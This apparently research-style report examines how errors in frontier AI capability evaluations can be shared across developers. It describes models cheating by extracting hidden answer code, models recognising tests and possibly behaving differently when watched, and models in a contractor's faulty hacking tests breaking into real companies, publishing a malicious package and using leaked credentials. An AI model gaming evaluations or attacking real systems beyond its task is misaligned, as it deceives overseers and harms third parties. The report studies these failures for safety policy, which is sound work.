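METR had therefore overstated the length of tasks the strongest models could complete 50% of the time and understated the length of those they could complete 80% of the time. Only the understatement could have made an inability claim wrong, if a developer had based the claim on the 80% figure. Overstating the 50% horizon makes a false alarm more likely. The 50% figure is often more relevant, because an attacker who can easily try again doesn't need an 80% success rate.

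The mistake affected models from many developers. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies. METR has also published time horizons alongside judgments about risk. In late 2025, it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be only a low-risk, incremental improvement and gave it a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A 20% correction is small compared with that range and would probably not have changed the conclusion.

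METR's other modelling choices matter more. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed the horizon up. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation they require.

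The human completion times are also uncertain. METR (2026) measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In its March analysis, METR calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It thinks allowing for this noise could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though it can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than METR believes, which would make every strong model look better than it is.

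METR publishes wide confidence intervals for each model's time horizon, often a factor of two in each direction, to allow for the choice of tasks. It calculates each model's interval separately, so the intervals don't show how far two models' horizons would move together if METR had chosen different tasks. Those movements are likely to be closely related because every model takes the same tasks.

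### Three horizons for one model

By June 2026, a rule about cheating made more difference than any of these statistical choices. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual ReAct scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had three ways to count these attempts:

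| How METR counts a detected cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | METR gives no interval |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures probably understates the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

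Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Mythos. The standard rule is reasonable for ordinary software work, and METR applies it to every developer's models, but it lowers a model's horizon more the more often the model cheats. A model that exploits weaknesses in its environment can therefore look less capable than an honest competitor. When the claim is about hacking, finding such a weakness could itself be a sign of hacking ability.

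METR believes that a model's cheating rate also depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions. If evaluators borrow each other's prompts, they could encourage cheating in several companies' models and then mark all of them down for it.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches even High, the level below Critical. METR's conclusion may well be right, but because part of the evidence came from OpenAI, it gives OpenAI's claim less independent support than a robust measurement would have.

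### Shared biology tests and a laboratory trial

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used virology questions or tasks that SecureBio created or helped create. A wrong answer in a shared key would lower several developers' scores, as it did in FrontierMath. OpenAI's 31% pass mark gives some protection against this, because it comes from virologists who answered SecureBio's questions. If they lost points to the same wrong answers, the pass mark is too low by a similar amount. But if those virologists were unusually good, the pass mark would be too high, and every developer that used it would tend to underrate its model.

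GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on OpenAI's other test of biological knowledge, which has a fixed threshold of 80%. If the answer key were wrong on 3% of the questions, and the model had lost those points despite knowing the answers, its true score would have been about 81.3%, above the threshold. For a model that OpenAI did not already treat as High, the same error could lead OpenAI to claim falsely that the model lacked the capability.

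On-screen questions cannot show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work. To test this directly, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models on five tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Independent judges assessed the results, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. Earlier studies of practical laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were short.

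The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the workflow, which was the primary endpoint. With a model, 5.2% of people succeeded, against 6.6% without one. If the two groups were about the same size, that is four people against five, and a standard 95% interval for the difference would run from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to about 7 points better. The result is therefore compatible with models doubling the success rate or considerably reducing it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

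This result does not prove that the models could not help. The trial is still the largest public one of its kind, so developers and governments looking for laboratory evidence have little else to cite. If several developers cited it to claim that their models cannot help, all of those claims would depend on the same nine successes and the same choice of participants, tasks and models. The models date from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Even if a newer trial found a larger effect, this one could still be right about the models it tested.

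### The same route missing everywhere

Each of these tests is based on a threat model, which describes how harm would happen, including who the attacker is, what they want, and which steps would be difficult for them. The developers' threat models for biology are similar. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern attackers with limited expertise, and the participants in the laboratory trial also had little experience. Focusing on novices is sensible because an AI model that makes them capable greatly increases the number of possible attackers.

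If the list of attack strategies omits a route, no proxy task will represent it, and a model can fail every test and still be able to help an attacker use that route. Better questions, more tokens and a correct answer key do not fix this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list omits a route that a capable model would make practical. Even perfect tests of everything on the list would leave that 10% chance of missing the danger. If all developers use the same list, the omission is in all their safety cases.

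Separate lists of routes would be safer only if different teams thought of different routes. People who have read the same reports and consulted the same specialists may well omit the same route, just as programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A government institute with secret intelligence could add routes that private teams don't know about, but if every developer then adopts the institute's list, they will all share its omissions.

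*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and notes that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Anticipating misuse is difficult partly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to. A threat model written for a chatbot may therefore leave out harms that become possible once the same model can run software and work alone for hours. Any omission risks understating the danger, but a threat model can also overstate it by assuming that attackers can easily do something that is hard in practice.

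### Tests that models recognise

A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and act differently than in ordinary use. If it tries less hard on a dangerous task, its score understates its ability. If it avoids misconduct because it suspects that someone is watching, it looks better behaved than it is, which can mislead a developer that relies on the model's good behaviour rather than its limited ability. Recognising a test can also raise a score, as it did when models remembered fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

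METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was mainly measuring capability and does not claim that this awareness lowered the horizon. It was more worried about how to interpret later tests of behaviour. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found the misconduct. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would wonder whether it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. GPT-6 Astra's suspicion of tests had similarly limited what Apollo Research could conclude about it.

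Several developers could share this problem because many tests have similar formats. They give the model a self-contained task, a few tools, a limit on its work and a way to submit a final answer. FrontierMath's published instructions to the model include the rule that a correct answer earns one point. Developers train their models on large amounts of public text, which can include descriptions of tests like these. Evaluators also reuse each other's software and scaffolds. A model could therefore recognise a new test from its format without having seen the questions, and models from competing companies could learn the same signs.

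It is not known how often this lowers scores on dangerous-capability tests. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and in Meta's follow-up on Muse Spark it seldom did. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. It helps less when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Two evaluators with similar-looking tests could then both record a low score from a capable model, and because they agreed, the developer would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

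## The faulty Irregular test environment at four developers

In 2026, models from four competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, broke into real computer systems during hacking tests run by one contractor, Irregular. They were able to do so because a mistake at Irregular gave test environments that were supposed to be sealed access to the internet. This was a failure of containment, and it is harder to establish whether it also distorted what the tests measured.

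Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded Irregular in 2023. According to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, the company is based in Tel Aviv, has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack in a simulated environment and scores how effectively it hacks the target. Sometimes Irregular deliberately makes the task impossible and bases the score on the techniques the model tries. It then recommends safeguards to the developer.

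Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, covering the new model, an older one for comparison and often other models. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours.

### A fictional company with a real domain

One of Irregular's most sophisticated sets of tests measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database, the live database a business runs on. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain that matched.

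The match would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but this one had live internet access. The model's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated company inside Irregular's own network, and the model should have had no route to anything else. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that neither knew about the open connection.

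Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden flag. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were also falsely told they had no internet access. A model that believed it had no internet access had some reason to treat any website it found as part of the exercise.

Most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

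### What the models did

Anthropic has published the most detail. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found a real company with the same name and broke into it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a different test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

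Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data but had not finished its audit. Meta said only that its models had breached another organisation in a similar way, and promised a full retrospective.

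Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies in May. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model guessed passwords in one run and used credentials from public repositories in two others. The fictional target again had the same name as a real business. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

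Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the matching domain. Competing companies' models may therefore have repeatedly broken into the same real business because of one badly chosen name and an open connection.

### How one review exposed the fault

The discovery began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Irregular. Anthropic then checked its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. It started reading transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them contained break-ins.

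On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all the relevant developers knew by late July. They took very different amounts of time to tell the public:

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When it found out | When it told the public |
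|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First known case in January; the three July cases date back to April | Found three itself by July 24; found the fourth after discovering more transcripts in August | July 30; fourth case on September 9 |
| OpenAI | Date not public | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | Date not public | Late July, according to Irregular | By August 7 |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

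Google took about seven weeks. It argued that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model caused no damage and disconnected when it discovered the mistake. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite the search, and nothing published suggests that these three had invited Gemini.

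The January case happened about six months before anyone noticed the fault. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the break-ins themselves. Irregular says its logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags much of what a model is supposed to do. Anthropic admits it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished.

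The fault was also hard for any one customer to find because incidents were rare. If they occurred in exactly 1 in 10,000 simulations, independently of each other, a batch of 5,000 would contain at least one only about 39% of the time, so a customer could easily have had the faulty environment and seen no incidents. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are a rate of about 1 in 23,500, but this does not confirm Irregular's rate, because Anthropic has not said how many of the runs it reviewed came from Irregular's tests.

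Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's models, but no other developer has described a search of this size.

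### One issue or several

Irregular says the public disclosures all refer to one underlying issue that came from a single scenario. According to Anthropic, the three incidents disclosed in July each involved a different scenario.

The accounts agree if the "issue" is the company name. That would explain why Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, and apparently Gemini, attacked the wrong business, but not Mythos 5's attack, which began with a document about a missing software package, or the research model's search for other targets. The only cause common to all the incidents is the open internet connection, which was present in at least three scenarios. Anthropic's account therefore better shows how far the fault spread. Removing the badly named scenario would not have prevented the other attacks.

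The Gemini case does not fully match Irregular's account either. Irregular describes a single instance in which a model ended up on a similarly named website and used publicly posted credentials. The reports on Gemini describe two runs with public credentials, which led to two different companies.

Irregular also said it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented. But the New York Times article described Irregular's post in August, when Google had still said nothing in public. Irregular had notified Google in late July, so either it did not count Google as a relevant customer or the statement was wrong.

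For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an article on the news site The Record, Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and could not give further details. By then it had informed Google. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and it says it wanted to respect each customer's disclosure process. But outsiders trying to judge how many developers had relied on the faulty tests had an incomplete answer for six more weeks.

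Lahav gave a fuller explanation at a conference in London on November 3. Bloomberg reports that he blamed human error and time pressure, and said the "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended for the specific tests. In his view, the models had not subverted any safeguards. He called the fix very straightforward and said Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, because the first known break-in was in January and Anthropic did not notify Irregular until July 27.

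Time pressure is a plausible cause, given the turnaround of two or three days. It is unclear how the same mistake got into several tests for four customers. Engineers may have copied one bad configuration from test to test, or they may have set up each test separately and repeated the mistake. If they copied it, one check of the original configuration would have protected every customer, but if they repeated it, Irregular would have needed to check each test before running it. Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, and nothing he said shows which happened.

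METR's investigation for Anthropic could settle some of this, at least for the four Claude incidents, but METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its two recent reviews of Anthropic's work cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that internal report from August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examines the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR has also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and reports no evidence that agents hacked third parties during them (METR, 2026).

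### How sophisticated the attacks were

Irregular plays down what the incidents reveal about the models. It says the matching domain lacked several common security practices, so most frontier models could easily exploit it. Its spokesperson told Martin that the incidents involved no sophisticated hacking and no sandbox escape, meaning that the models did not break through the barriers around the test. Martin points out that this fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package.

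The techniques seem to have been basic. Anthropic lists weak passwords and services that required no login, and OpenAI also describes a basic vulnerability. The persistence was more unusual. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register an account on PyPI, and it spent a long time looking for a phone number to sign up for an email address, and for money to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

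Outside experts disagreed about how impressive this was. Andrew Schoka, who runs the AI security company Hardshell, told the New York Times that such hacks normally come from state-backed groups with months of planning. The published details do little to support that comparison. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said that developers do not know how to contain the models, "let alone how to safely test" them. The incidents support her point better. Testers have to decide how strong containment should be before they know what the model can do. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities, thought that firms like Irregular were necessary but needed better safeguards.

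Google and Anthropic also drew different conclusions about their models' behaviour. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". In July, Anthropic likewise considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

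The evidence for this change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise signs of the real internet, but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the flag.

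This is a warning about safety claims other than inability claims, which do not depend on good behaviour. A developer that argues its model would behave well, or that its restrictions would contain the model, has to explain why a mistake in a test environment led to attacks on strangers.

### Whether the open connection changed any scores

Neither Irregular nor its customers report a corrected score in their published accounts, and no published finding so far shows that the fault made an inability claim false. But the accounts don't contain enough information to rule out an effect.

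Open internet access could make a model look more capable than a sealed test would, because the model could download tools or look up known weaknesses in the software it was attacking. A higher score would not make an inability claim false, and it might be more realistic, since a real attacker also has the internet. Irregular itself argues that some tests need controlled internet access for that reason.

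But the connection could also lower a score by distracting the model from capturing the flag. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to publish a package on the real PyPI, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another. If Irregular scored only captured flags, a run in which the model broke into a real security company would have counted as a failure. Irregular sometimes scores techniques instead, and Anthropic does not say which rule applied.

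Some of the tasks may also have been unsolvable, which would be more worrying for inability claims. In at least two of the Anthropic incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had difficulty reaching its simulated target. If the target was offline or the task had no solution within the test, every model would have failed, however capable. Such a fault could lower several developers' scores at once, even in runs where no model reached the real internet. Anthropic seems to have taken this possibility seriously, because it has since added a hacking task with no legitimate solution to its own tests and has asked partners to confirm that their challenges are solvable. It has not said that Irregular's tasks were unsolvable by mistake.

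The number of break-ins is a poor guide to how many scores the fault could have affected. Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 counts incidents, not how many runs had an open connection or in how many the model used it harmlessly, for example to download a tool. Harmless use could have changed scores without putting any outside company at risk. To check whether scores changed, Irregular would have to identify every affected run and repeat a sample in a sealed environment with the same models and budgets. If the scores matched, its customers could keep their old results.

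A few bad runs would probably make little difference to the result of a large test. In Irregular's later assessment of GPT-6 Astra, for example, one challenge out of 226 was worth less than half a percentage point. Bad runs could matter more if a developer's conclusion depended on one realistic, multi-stage scenario that the model had attempted only a few times. The faulty tests included scenarios of that kind.

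The fault's importance also depends on which claims the tests supported. Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 was unable to hack, so an underestimate in Irregular's tests would not have made such a claim false. OpenAI's claim that the GPT-5.6 models were below Critical concerned hardened targets, so breaking into a poorly protected website does not contradict it. OpenAI also has not named the model involved. Outsiders cannot tell which Google and Meta models ran in the faulty environment or what the companies concluded from the results.

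The episode was a common-cause failure of containment, in which one contractor's error defeated the isolation that four developers were relying on. Anthropic concedes that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. But the case doesn't provide a figure for β, the shared fraction of evaluation errors, because Irregular's customers could all have had the same containment flaw in their test environments and still have drawn correct conclusions about their models' abilities.

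### The pause in cyber testing

The incidents affected the supply of evidence. OpenAI reported on August 4 that Irregular had paused the affected evaluations. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. Any customer waiting for results from those tests had to wait for the same repairs.

Anthropic's halt went further, though its scope is not entirely clear. In its July account, the company says it stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes a halt only to cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a pause in external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and a brief pause in internal ones. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by then, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days.

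During that time, the company could still use old results, public tests of models already on sale and what its staff had learned from working with a new model. It could not get a new outside measurement of an unreleased model's hacking ability with the usual cyber safeguards removed. Irregular's mistake also delayed evaluators who had not made it, because Anthropic resumed outside testing only once its new requirements for all partners were in place. By then Anthropic had a second reason for caution, because Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in tests by UK AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

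During a pause like this, a developer that relied on its models' inability to hack would have to choose between delaying a new model because of the contractor's error and releasing it on schedule, in which case it would base its claim on results from older models or on its own tests. Anthropic had less at stake because it already relied on safeguards against hacking. The company has not said whether the pause delayed any tests of Mythos 5.1, the model it assessed in September.

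## How a common judgment can support a coordinated response

A shared evaluator can spread a correct finding to several developers as widely as it spreads its mistakes. Suppose a tester trusted by all the developers finds that one company's model can do something dangerous. Because the tester uses the same test for every company, the other developers can see how their own models compare. If the tester publishes the result, each developer also knows that its competitors have seen it. The developers can then begin a response they agreed on beforehand, such as adding safeguards or stopping a training run, without a long argument about whose test to believe.

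Separate evaluators would make a coordinated response harder. If one company's model scored 40% on one set of questions and a competitor's scored 60% on another, nobody could say which was more dangerous, or whether either result should trigger that response.

### Why a private result is not enough

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two developers have agreed to restrict their models on Monday if a tester finds a certain ability and both of them have heard about it. On Friday the tester phones each developer separately to report that it has found the ability. Both now know the result, but neither knows whether the other got a call, so neither can be sure that the agreement applies.

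The first developer could email the second to say that it knows about the finding, but it can't be sure that the email arrived. If the second developer replies, it can't be sure that the reply arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message. A single conference call removes this doubt because each developer hears the finding and knows that the other is hearing it too, and a published report has nearly the same effect.

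In practice, most people would be satisfied after one or two replies. But evaluators often report in private, and some need a developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Several competitors could therefore receive the same warning without being sure the others had received it.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, the best-known plan for a response agreed in advance. Felstead (2025) describes its five steps in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows such a capability, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers receive a notice and pause work on their similar models. During the pause, researchers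 study the capability and put precautions in place. Work resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, and Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law:

| Version | Who commits to what | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody commits to anything, but developers face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
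| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other to have a third party test their models, to report failures and to pause | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, including one at a competitor | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation obliges developers to pause | None |

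The main legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition. But they usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without weighing the benefits, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. Good intentions may not make it legal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the antitrust laws.

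For the mutual auditor, Felstead suggests an analogy with sports, where courts weigh the benefits of agreements between teams because teams cannot stage a competition without agreeing on rules. The analogy is imperfect, since an AI developer can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its competitors. Even a friendly federal government could not remove all the antitrust risk, because states and private companies can also bring cases. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

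Sharing a test result carries less legal risk than promising to act on it, although Felstead notes that exchanging commercially sensitive information can also cause legal trouble.

The first practical problem is deciding what should trigger a response. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. This makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk, and harder still to set a clear red line. OpenAI's Charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. But it never defines "close", and Felstead objects that this leaves the promise without a threshold.

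Developers would also have to decide which of their models are similar to one they have never seen. The notice would have to contain enough detail for this without revealing trade secrets or showing attackers what to try.

Current promises to notify others are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only 50% for sharing information with competitors and governments, because its policy relies on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The developer aims to tell the authorities about a dangerous capability if the risk is "unmitigated" and material. If it believed its safeguards had dealt with the risk, it could keep the discovery to itself, even if a competitor with a similar model had no such safeguards.

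### What a tester learns from several developers' models

An evaluator with one client can see that client's models improve, but cannot easily tell whether the whole industry is improving at the same rate. UK AISI can, because it tests several companies' models on the same tasks. For hacking, it tracks the best models' 80% time horizon, a measure that METR also uses for software tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, so the trend did not depend on one unusual release.

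A tester that recognises a trend can warn people before the next model arrives. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, said that developers would probably produce more models able to attack poorly protected systems. The institute had found a comparable model from OpenAI by the end of that month.

A tester that finds a dangerous ability in one company's model can also look for it in competing models, and may not need to name the first company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a more formal system for the United States. Congress would appoint a government coordinator to receive reports of capabilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses and pass them to "defender" agencies, which could prepare for the harmful uses. Developers, agencies and outside experts would also develop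 a common language for describing these capabilities and deciding which are urgent. Without one, the coordinator might not realise that reports from two companies describe the same danger.

Developers can also warn each other without a tester. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025. The models were already public, so attackers would already have had access to any dangerous ability the tests found.

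A government institute that knows of secret attack methods could test every company's models against them and report only whether each model had passed. The companies would have to trust the verdict because they could not check the test. Secrecy would also make common knowledge harder to create, because the institute could not publish the finding. It would have to brief the companies together or tell each one which others it had informed.

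It is unclear whether CAISI may share one company's test results with another, because the announcement of its testing agreements, as Axios describes it, does not settle the question.

### Three decisions about biological risk in 2025

Between May and early August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each strengthened the safeguards on a new model because it might help people with limited skills or resources make a biological weapon. At first sight, this looks like the coordinated response that a common judgment should make possible.

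| Developer | Date and model | What the developer did | Its stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May, Claude Opus 4 | Released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections | Clearly better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks; some outside testers found it qualitatively different from earlier models |
| OpenAI | 17 July, ChatGPT agent | Treated the product as High in biology and chemistry | A small improvement on models that were already "on the cusp" of High |
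| Google | 1 August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Added safeguards after the model reached an early-warning threshold | The judgment of 8 internal and 7 external experts, together with the model's general capabilities |

The three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous enough to need the new protections. They gave up an inability claim before anyone had shown it to be false.

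If a shared finding had caused these decisions, the companies would probably cite it, and they don't. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that soon after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next top model so that they would be ready before they were needed. Anthropic released that model, Opus 4, alongside a lighter one, Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the older protections. It was therefore responding to the abilities of one model, not to a general verdict on what AI could now do.

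All three developers drew on SecureBio's work, and Anthropic also consulted it about how an attack might happen. But the shared questions do not explain the timing. When OpenAI ran several models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, all of them, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%, and ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

SecureBio's own testing of ChatGPT agent found a clearer improvement. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. This result may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but the company attributed the decision to small improvements that had accumulated over several models.

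The outside evidence was less decisive for Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports interim results from unnamed independent groups, which found some increase in capability but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would spot. Google relied mainly on the 15 experts it had asked how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save.

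The most likely explanation is that the companies had similar models and each reached its decision mainly through its own testing. When competing models gain an ability at about the same time, developers' claims that their models lack it can fail together, and developers can also give up those claims together.

Shared judgment could still have influenced the developers earlier and less visibly. They were worried about similar attackers, and Anthropic discussed the difficult steps in making a weapon at a meeting of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Discussions like this may have led the developers to set similar thresholds, which they then reached at similar times. OpenAI and Google may also have paid attention to Anthropic's announcement in May, though their published reasons neither confirm this nor rule it out.

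### Two developers on one cyber range

UK AISI's 2026 hacking tests came closer to a common judgment, because one institute gave two companies' models the same task and published both results. In The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack, a model starts without passwords and has to take over a network of about 20 machines. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

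GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first result as 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's post in May gives 3 of 10. The two companies' models were also close on a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the difference is within the margin of error.

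Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the attack, but not to measure how reliably it does so. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If developers had agreed to act when a model finished at least 3 times in 10, GPT-5.5's first result would not have triggered the response, but its second would have. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short of this threshold in about 38% of such tests. A lower threshold, such as one success, would miss such a model less often but would trigger more responses to lucky runs.

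Anthropic and OpenAI made different decisions about release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release. When UK AISI published its findings on GPT-5.5, Willison (2026) pointed out that the model was comparable to Mythos but already generally available.

UK AISI's public report cannot have caused Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos, because Anthropic announced the model before the report appeared. The institute tested Mythos before its release, so Anthropic could have known the results privately. But the comparison with GPT-5.5 came later and did not lead to a common policy on access.

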